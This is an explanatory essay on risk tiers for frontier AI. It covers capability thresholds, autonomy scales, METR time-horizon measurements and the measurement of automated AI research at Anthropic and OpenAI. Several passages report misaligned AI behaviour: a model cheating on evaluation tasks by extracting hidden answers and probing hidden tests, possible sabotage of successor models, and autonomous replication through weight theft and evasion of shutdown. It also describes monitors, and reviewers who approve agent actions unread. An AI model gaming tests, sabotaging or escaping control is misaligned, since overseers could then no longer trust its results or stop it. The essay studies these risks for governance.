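# Levels of AI Autonomy and Automated AI Research as a Basis for Risk Tiers

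## What a risk tier is and what it needs

A risk tier is a category of AI systems, defined in advance, to which particular safeguards or restrictions apply. The companies that build the most capable AI systems use tiers to decide how closely to guard a new model, who may use it and whether to release it. Lawmakers in Europe and California have begun to write tiers and thresholds into their rules. Many tiers concern an AI system's ability to help with weapons or hacking. Others depend on how long a system can work without a person directing it, and on how much of AI development it can take over or speed up.

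The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a British government definition, under which a frontier model can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the frontier moves as models improve. California's transparency law for frontier AI, *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), instead uses the amount of training computation. According to National Law Review, the threshold is more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties apply to developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

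A developer makes such a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. The developer first trains the model on huge quantities of text and other data (pretraining), then on narrower material that teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools (post-training). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both stages.

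AI research and development is the work of making these models better. Say a researcher suspects that more worked proofs in the training data would improve a model's mathematics. She has to decide whether the question justifies the computing time, design a comparison between small models trained with and without the extra proofs, change the training code, start the runs, restart them when they crash, and work out whether the difference in scores is real. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, divided a frontier company's research workflow into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering was easier to automate than generating ideas. A claim that a model "can do AI research" may therefore refer to quite different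 shares of this work.

A safety framework is the published policy in which a developer states its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. The first appeared in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to write one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares twelve frameworks. Typically, the company names the capabilities it is worried about, commits to testing for them, and lists the safeguards it will add, such as tighter protection of the weights and limits on use. Nine of the twelve include capability thresholds, and eight include conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

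### The four parts of a tier

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest discussion of tiers as such. The memo followed a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It defines tiers as categories of expected harm, each with safeguards and responses settled beforehand. Drawing up tiers makes a company say which levels of risk it considers serious or unacceptable, and commit to a response, before it has a finished model it wants to sell.

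To guide a decision, a tier needs a description of a capability level, a test for that level, a rule for borderline results, and a consequence. In an invented tier for AI research, the level is that a model can run, without help, a machine-learning experiment that would take a skilled engineer a week. The test consists of twenty such experiments, and a model that succeeds at ten has reached the level. Because a noisy test can understate a model's ability, the company places a model in the tier if it succeeds at seven or more. The company then moves the model's weights to a more tightly guarded system, and a person reviews every change the model makes to training code.

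Now a new model succeeds at nine of the twenty tasks. With all four parts in place, the model is in the tier and the safeguards apply. Without a consequence, everyone can agree that the model has reached the level, but nothing happens. Without a test, two honest managers can read the same description and disagree about whether the model fits it, with no way to settle the matter. With a test but no described level, the score isn't tied to any danger, and nobody can judge whether the tasks were the right ones or what should replace them when they become outdated.

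The borderline rule is needed because a model at the threshold can miss the cut-off by chance. If a model's true success rate is exactly one in two and the tasks are independent, it will score nine or fewer about 41% of the time, and a simple cut-off at ten would miss it. A company eager to launch has every reason to treat a nine as evidence that its model is below the level. Lowering the trigger to seven cuts the chance of a miss to about 6%, but some models that are below the level will then get safeguards they did not need.

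Caputo and colleagues call this allowance a safety buffer. They would make it wider where measurement is worse and in higher tiers, where mistakes do more harm. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI accept a similar duty under its part on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They agree to define measurable tiers by capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They add a safety margin to allow for abilities that grow after testing, safeguards that attackers get round, and weak elicitation, where testers do too little to bring out what the model can do. They also describe the safeguards each tier would require, and go ahead with a model only if they find its risk acceptable.

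Caputo and colleagues describe two arrangements for what follows when a model is assigned to a tier. Under a risk budget, the company chooses from a menu of safeguards, each with an estimate of how much it lowers the risk, until the model drops into an acceptable tier. Alternatively, a regulator lists the safeguards for each tier, and every company applies them regardless of cost. Under a risk budget, anyone who invents a cheaper safeguard benefits, but the budget depends on estimates of effectiveness that are still poor, which is a reason to prefer the list for now. Neither arrangement helps much if attackers can remove the safeguards. In that case, according to the memo, an extremely capable model may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever safeguards the company adds.

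One test before launch is also not enough. The memo's schedule starts before pretraining with a forecast based on planned compute and data, followed by tests at checkpoints during training, after pretraining and after post-training. The schedule continues after release because a model can become more dangerous even if its weights never change. Someone may build better software around it or find new prompts that bypass its refusals.

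All of this assumes that the company will not move the threshold when a model reaches it. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that criteria set in advance make this harder. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same point about the EU code, under which companies choose their own tolerance for risk but cannot adjust it at will as a release approaches. They can still revise the whole framework between models, though signatories must log how and why. However, a company that cannot argue about the threshold has more to gain from a low measurement.

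### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A risk tier can describe the amount of compute used to train a model, what the model can do, or the harm it may cause. People sometimes conflate these. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for levels defined by capability.

A compute threshold is a quantity of training compute. Developers know the figure early, outsiders can check it, and more compute has generally meant a more capable model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations; California's figure is ten times higher. But compute is only loosely linked to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, warns that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models that have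 none. A threshold also becomes outdated quickly. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter wrote it with 5 to 15 companies in mind, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) concludes that compute should be used only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

That closer look is usually a capability evaluation, which is a test of what the model can do. A capability threshold is a specified level of ability at which new safeguards become necessary. The Frontier Model Forum's example of a threshold is a system that gives clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

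Other industries have used risk thresholds for longer than AI has, and their thresholds combine likelihood with severity. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Caputo and colleagues sketch a similar approach for AI, in which a company might tolerate a 1% chance of serious harm but refuse a 5% chance.

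A model's risk depends on more than its capabilities. The same model poses a different risk when a dozen employees use it under tight security than when anyone can download it, and the risk also depends on how many people want to do harm with it. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose that companies derive capability thresholds from the risk they will accept. A company first sets a limit on that risk. It then draws up a risk model, which maps the steps that lead from a capability to a harm, and uses it to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk crosses the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

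Some invented figures show how this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose that ten groups a year would try to use a model in an attack, that safeguards stop nine in ten of them, and that a group that gets through succeeds with probability *p*, which rises with the model's ability. The expected number of successful attacks each year is 10 × 0.1 × *p*, or *p*. If the limit is one successful attack in a thousand years, *p* must stay below 0.001, so the capability threshold is the point at which the model's help would raise a group's chance of success to 0.001. But if a hundred groups would try, *p* must stay below 0.0001 to meet the same limit, and a model just under the original threshold would exceed that limit almost tenfold.

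AI companies are badly placed to know whether the number is ten or a hundred. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious groups. There is also little data from past incidents, the worst outcomes are rare and severe, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. But a developer can already run a capability evaluation on its own computers. As a compromise, the paper recommends defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model.

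Companies have mostly taken the last step without the earlier ones. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the usual practice as comparing test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. This practice can overstate or understate risk. Koessler and colleagues found that companies asked whether an ability *could* lead to disaster but seldom how likely that was, which tends to make thresholds too strict. Caputo and colleagues worry more about understated risk. A capability evaluation shows only the least a model can do, and it can miss a model that is weak on the tested tasks but strong on a neighbouring one. Signatories of the EU code must now also estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they may use words ("moderate", "critical") where they lack numbers.

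In AI research, the link between capability and risk is especially indirect, since a model that writes training code harms nobody by doing so. The harm would come from later models or other people's use of them. METR's central worry is that automated research could produce dangerous abilities faster than developers can put oversight and safeguards in place, although people dispute how far faster research raises risk. A model that does much of the work on its successors could also sabotage them, and OpenAI's 2025 framework listed hidden vulnerabilities in safeguard code among the problems the company wanted to study. Anthropic treats sabotage and automated research as separate subjects in its risk reporting, and METR has published separate reviews of the two. Someone who steals the weights of a model that speeds up research gains, in effect, extra research staff, and can use them to develop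 further powerful models with no safeguards. Caputo and colleagues would have developers protect the weights from the start of pretraining, and they say a regulator might reasonably require this safeguard whatever it costs.

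## Levels of autonomous operation

Autonomous operation means carrying out a task with many steps without a person directing or approving each step. Developers call systems that work this way agents. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it run commands, browse the web or send messages until the task is finished.

People use "autonomy" to mean three different things: how much a system is permitted to do before it has to ask someone, how long a task it can finish unaided, and whether it can sustain itself by obtaining money and computers and running copies of itself. A company sets the permissions and can change them quickly by editing a configuration file. Task length and self-sustaining ability depend on the model and the software around it, so someone has to measure them.

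### Permission

Engineers were grading how much a machine may do on its own long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. AI researchers often cite *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, which grades autonomy by the role the AI plays alongside a person. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, Morris and colleagues expected more capable models to make higher levels of autonomy possible.

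Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, adapt that scale to decide who should have access to which systems. They propose an open tier for learning, a tier for research and development with identified users, and a top tier for vetted organisations only. Regulators would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety record. The system would then fall into the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates.

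The table shows the two scales beside the levels of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Each row lists levels with the same number, but a 3 on one scale isn't equivalent to a 3 on another.

| Level | Morris and colleagues | Toh and Jain | SAE driving automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Responds only to direct prompts | Human drives; the car may warn or brake briefly |
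| 1 | Tool: human controls the task, AI automates minor parts | Uses tools within a single turn, with human confirmation | Car steers or controls speed; human does the rest |
| 2 | Consultant: AI has a substantial role, but only when asked | Carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints | Car steers and controls speed; human watches the road |
| 3 | Collaborator: human and AI work as equals | Works for long periods with delegated authority over external actions | Car drives in set conditions; human takes over on request |
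| 4 | Expert: AI leads, human guides or does subtasks | Can acquire resources, start sub-agents or modify its own deployment | Car drives in set conditions; no human needs to take over |
| 5 | Agent: AI works with full autonomy | No such level | Car drives wherever a human could |

SAE's levels are based on how the driver and car divide the work. The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3, where the car takes over watching the road. Knowing who had that job is useful after a crash, but the levels don't rank cars by danger. A level 4 shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace can do less harm than a level 2 car on a motorway whose driver has stopped paying attention. SAE also ties levels 3 and 4 to stated conditions, such as particular roads, speeds or weather. The AI scales in the table have no equivalent, although Toh and Jain rate the field of use separately.

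Toh and Jain treat autonomy as a measure of danger. At levels 3 and 4, it pushes a system toward the top tier even if its capability alone would put it in the middle one, because they think autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) likewise orders agents by how little input they need from a user, and argues that risk rises with each level. This seems right for one system doing one job, because fewer checkpoints mean fewer chances to catch a mistake. But a system at level 3 isn't necessarily more dangerous than a different system at level 2, and the same is true of cars.

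Level 4 of the Toh and Jain scale is also ambiguous in a way that matters for tiers. A system that "can acquire resources" might be one whose owner has given it a company credit card, or one that could get money without anyone's permission. In the first case, the owner can stop the spending by cancelling the card.

### Task length and the time horizon

The standard measure of task length is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

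METR uses a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score. Time Horizon 1.1, the version that METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish a task in two hours and eight hours, METR counts it as a four-hour task (the square root of 2 × 8). Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates, mostly from experts.

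Next the model attempts every task six times, working through software that gives it tools and feeds back the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which it publishes its measurements, explains that reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them where necessary. The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

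p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where *p* is 0.8.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, which makes β about 0.86. The curve predicts a 20% chance of success on a 25-hour task and a 99% chance on a task that takes a person about a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

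A fivefold gap between the two horizons is realistic, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper on the method, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. Some of that gap may come from the choice of curve. METR (2026) reported that the standard fit is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the curve. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to the same model, a fivefold gap would shrink to about 1.6-fold. A company that used an 80% horizon to define a tier would therefore need to specify the curve too.

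How capable agents appear depends on the success rate chosen. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. METR's 50% horizon for the leading model in January 2026 was about five hours.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can run by itself, but agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each do one. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance at each one. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon it put at about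 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest values

The early version of METR's paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The current version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives OpenAI's o3 about 110 minutes and reports that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January she had forecast that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

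Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly sampling its tasks at random and refitting the curve. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, only five of those have measured human times, and none is longer than 30 hours. When a model passes almost every task, there is little evidence of where its success rate would fall to one half, so results on a few long tasks can move the estimate by many hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

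Cheating became a further obstacle in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and on others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same software. Cheating doesn't show whether a model can do the task legitimately, and the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating attempts.

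On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from press reports, and a working week on the new tasks isn't strictly comparable with 12 hours on the old ones. Still, they suggest faster growth than Cotra's central forecast.

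Models did much worse where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even among fields where a program can check the answer, METR (2026) reported in a January note that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software tasks.

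Estimates from companies' own work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 23% and 13% in March. That puts the task length at which agents succeed half the time at a little over two hours, far short of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. He attributes this to the selection of tasks that can be graded automatically.

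Naam is right that a week-long horizon doesn't mean a manager can hand over a week of work. METR makes much the same point, noting that its tasks are unusually clean and that its human times are for someone new to the project, who takes longer than an insider. But a person misusing a model can choose clean tasks and try again, so someone placing the model in a risk tier wants to know what it could do under favourable conditions, and the higher number is the more cautious one to use for that purpose.

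### Self-sustaining operation

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to obtain computing power, use it to run copies of itself and keep them running without human help. It worries researchers because a developer can normally stop a model by shutting down its servers, but couldn't stop copies this way if they were running on machines it didn't control. OpenAI's and Google's first safety frameworks had autonomy tiers that drew on this idea.

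The system would need a copy of its own weights, which for a closed model means stealing them from the developer. It would need money and an account with a company that rents out suitable chips, and some of these companies check customers' identities. It would then have to install the model, get it working, and keep it running through crashes, unpaid bills and attempts to shut it down. Researchers can't safely let a model try all of this on the open internet, so they test the parts separately in controlled settings.

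*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested self-replication with 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks covered obtaining resources, copying weights out of a secured system, replicating onto new computers and persisting there. The five models tested could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and extract weights from behind simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The institute concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

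Those scores allowed ten attempts at each task and counted one success as a pass, so a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts would pass slightly more than half the time. This scoring is fair for renting a server, where a failed attempt does little harm, but too generous for stealing weights, where the first failure may alert the security team. Passing each part separately is also easier than passing them all in a row. A model with an 80% chance at each of four independent stages would complete the whole chain about 41% of the time.

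In December 2025 the institute reported that two newer models had succeeded in more than 60% of its replication tests, though it thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Both results are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of under an hour, so its failure to keep copies running is weak evidence that a model that can finish a week-long engineering task would also fail.

### A weak model left alone and a strong model that must ask

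A company might leave an agent running all weekend with access to email and a file server, even though the agent uses a weak model with a 50% horizon of ten minutes. The same company might require a person to approve every command issued by a second agent, which uses a strong model with a 50% horizon of a week. The weak agent has much more autonomy if autonomy means permission (level 3 on the Toh and Jain scale, against level 1 or 2 for the strong agent), but less if it means task length. The agents' permissions don't show whether either model could replicate itself, though only the strong model is a serious candidate.

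The weak agent is unlikely to carry out an elaborate plan. If each step has an even chance of success, a ten-step plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. The agent can still delete the wrong folder or send a confidential file to a stranger, but narrow access, backups and a spending limit would contain most of the damage. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents in roughly this position. They sent email, ran commands and managed files unaided, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back to their owner. This ability separates level 3 from level 2 on Mirsky's scale, which the paper uses.

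How much the approvals restrict the strong agent depends on whether the reviewer reads each command. If a week-long task takes 2,000 commands and the reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes nearly 17 hours. A tired reviewer will start approving commands unread, and the agent will then have the freedom of level 3 while still being labelled level 1. The approval step is also separate from the model, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any approvals. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and shows how a developer can vary it while the model, its tools and its environment stay the same.

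Under Toh and Jain's rule, both agents could end up in the top tier, the weak one because of its freedom and the strong one because of its ability, even though they need different safeguards. Permission is a reasonable basis for rules about a particular deployment, such as what an agent may access and who monitors it, but a poor basis for deciding how well to guard a model's weights. If the company relied on permission for that, the strong model's weights could stay under light security for months, until someone turned off the approval prompts and moved the model into a higher tier.

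## Levels of automation in AI research

Research automation is the share of AI research and engineering work that AI systems do, together with how much human direction that work still needs. Unlike autonomy, which is a property of a system, it describes a body of work and who does it. It depends on both what the models can do and whether people use them. A company that bars agents from its training code for security reasons will have almost no automation there, however good its model is.

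AI use varies widely even within one company. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. In January, the median researcher had used agents only modestly. The growth came partly from better models and partly from people learning to use them, but nobody can separate the two effects from usage figures alone.

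The purpose of a tier determines whether a model's ability or its actual use matters more. A company deciding how well to guard a model's weights should consider what a thief could do with the model's full abilities, even if the company itself makes little use of them. To find out whether its staff still understand and check the work that goes into the next model, the company should measure actual use.

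### Epoch AI's scale

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks. For the American economy they use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs, but its tasks are too broad for studying the automation of AI research. One task listed for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed list of tasks at frontier AI companies. Its six categories follow the research cycle: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results and communicating them.

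The categories divide into subcategories and then into tasks. "Running", for example, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that customers use stable. Epoch AI split a task further whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It also made finer divisions where the work calls for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI makes such choices.

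Anthropic, which has adopted Epoch AI's ratings from 0 to 5, calls them AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Label | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
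| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

AL3 and AL4 differ in who manages the steps of a task, though the agent may write the same code at both levels. Suppose a training run keeps crashing. At AL3, a researcher asks an agent to read the logs, picks one of the three causes it suggests, tells it to write a fix, and restarts the run herself. At AL4, she asks the agent to get the run finished by Friday. The agent finds the cause, fixes it, restarts the run and reports back, and she checks that its explanation makes sense.

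The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is blurry because people make corrections at both levels. One correction in an afternoon is compatible with AL4, and one every ten minutes sounds like AL3, but the scale doesn't set a threshold between them. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also warns that a list drawn from human work may not capture what matters if AI systems make progress in a quite different way.

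### Anthropic's index

Outsiders have little evidence for applying such a scale. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published one of the more informative releases, a prototype R&D Automation Index based on Epoch AI's levels.

Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which leaves roughly two-thirds at AL3. Anthropic found no measured area at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as requiring a system to identify a problem, work out what needs doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without people. Epoch AI's wording is less demanding. Under it, an agent that restarts crashed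 runs all night with nobody watching could be at AL5 for that task, even though a person decided that the run was worth doing. Some tasks may therefore already run without people in areas that Anthropic rates below AL5.

To make the ratings, Anthropic had its own models examine internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. This is easy enough to repeat every few months, which a survey of busy researchers might not be. But the records are incomplete. If a researcher talks a colleague out of a bad experiment in person, there is no message to show it, and the agent that later runs the better experiment may get credit for leading. When agents write the status reports, the rater is relying on a model's account of its own work. Claude may also judge Claude's contributions too generously or too harshly, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in its product looking capable.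 Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

The rise is still hard to dismiss. If half of the August AL4 ratings were too generous, the true figure would be 13%, still far above February's. A constant bias couldn't produce the trend, though a change in the rating model or in what staff write down could contribute to it. People outside the company could check the ratings by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of employees. They would be well placed to do this.

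A 26-fold rise in the AL4 share also doesn't mean that Claude contributes 26 times as much. If a lot of work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised much of it to AL4 at once.

At this scale, it is unclear what counts as supervising. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so they do not replace a researcher who checks whether an experiment was sound. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything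 their agents produce. When a person approves work without reading it, the task moves from AL4 toward AL5, regardless of its assigned rating.

### How the weighting changes the share

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, puts Claude's share of the code the company merged in May at more than 80%. That figure and the 26% can both be right, because only some of the tasks produce code, and a line counts as Claude's whether Claude led the work or a researcher specified every function.

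Even if everyone agrees on the level of each task, the automated share depends on how the tasks are weighted. The table uses the example of the researcher who wants to know whether more worked proofs in the training data would make a model better at mathematics. It divides her project into ten tasks, with invented levels and numbers. The hours are what a skilled person would need without AI. The importance points, which add up to 100, are a research lead's judgement of how much the project's value depends on doing each task well.

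| Task | Level | Hours | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the question justifies the computing time | AL1 | 4 | 20 |
| Design the comparison | AL3 | 6 | 15 |
| Collect and clean the proofs | AL4 | 40 | 10 |
| Change the training code | AL4 | 30 | 6 |
| Write the mathematics test | AL3 | 20 | 10 |
| Start and watch the runs | AL4 | 40 | 4 |
| Repair and restart crashed runs | AL4 | 20 | 3 |
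| Work out whether the difference is real | AL3 | 20 | 12 |
| Write up the results | AL4 | 10 | 2 |
| Decide whether to use the proofs in the next large model | AL1 | 10 | 18 |

AI leads five of the ten tasks, or 50%. Those five would take a person 140 of the 200 hours, or 70%, but carry only 25 of the 100 importance points, or 25%. If the company counts every task at AL3 or above, as in Anthropic's figure of more than 90%, the shares become 80% by number of tasks, 93% by hours and 62% by importance.

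The share can also be measured by the hours people spend now, but automation then seems to shrink as AI gets better at the work. Suppose supervising the five AL4 tasks takes a tenth of the original 140 hours, and the other tasks take as long as before. People then spend 14 hours on the AL4 tasks and 60 on the rest, so the AL4 share falls from 70% to 19%.

Counting tasks is also a flawed measure, because the count depends on how the work is divided. If the researcher lists "start and watch the runs" as three tasks instead of one, AI leads seven of twelve, or 58%. People also do more of a task when it becomes easier. If she has agents repeat the five AL4 tasks for ten different sets of proofs and does the other five tasks once, AI leads 50 of 55 pieces of work, or 91%, even though the models are no more capable than before.

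Importance seems the most relevant weight for a risk tier, because a company that has automated only its chores is in a different position from one that has also automated its decisions. It is also the easiest weight to dispute. A second research lead might give the two decisions 10 points each, for a total of 20 instead of 38, and a company that wanted a low figure could choose the lead whose weights produced one. If companies published the level of each task, along with the hours and the weights, outsiders could recalculate the figure using weights they chose themselves.

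Some evidence suggests that AI's share of the work at Anthropic is lower when measured by importance. METR reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but had also found that development had roughly doubled in speed in a year.

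### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI uses named milestones instead of an index. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It uses the term for a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

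The definition doesn't specify a success rate, a cost or a limit on how much direction the system can receive, so it's hard to say what would have counted as missing the goal. A system that finished one three-day task in five, with a researcher stepping in every hour, might qualify. On Epoch AI's scale, the intern would be around AL3 or AL4 for well-defined tasks, and lower for choosing and defining them. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

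Alongside the announcement, OpenAI published figures on how its research organisation uses agents. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For example, four agents that try to fix the same bug in parallel count for four times as many hours as one agent that fixes it.

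Wilmers and colleagues give a higher ratio for Anthropic, where interactive agents logged six hours for every employee hour in August, but their study covers the whole company, including sales and legal staff. Agents there spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Comparing the two ratios requires knowing whether they include waiting time. If the Anthropic ratio does, six agent-hours would contain only about 1.2 hours of activity.

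OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated the output. By August every category had grown, with marked increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. This is consistent with people making decisions and agents carrying them out, but tokens are a poor measure of planning, since a decision to cancel a project can take one sentence while the project's code may take thousands of lines.

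Better evidence of replacement comes from changes in how OpenAI researchers get help. Several teams had held office hours for colleagues whose experiments were failing. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Researchers who needed help chose to ask agents instead, so agents took over a recognisable part of their colleagues' jobs.

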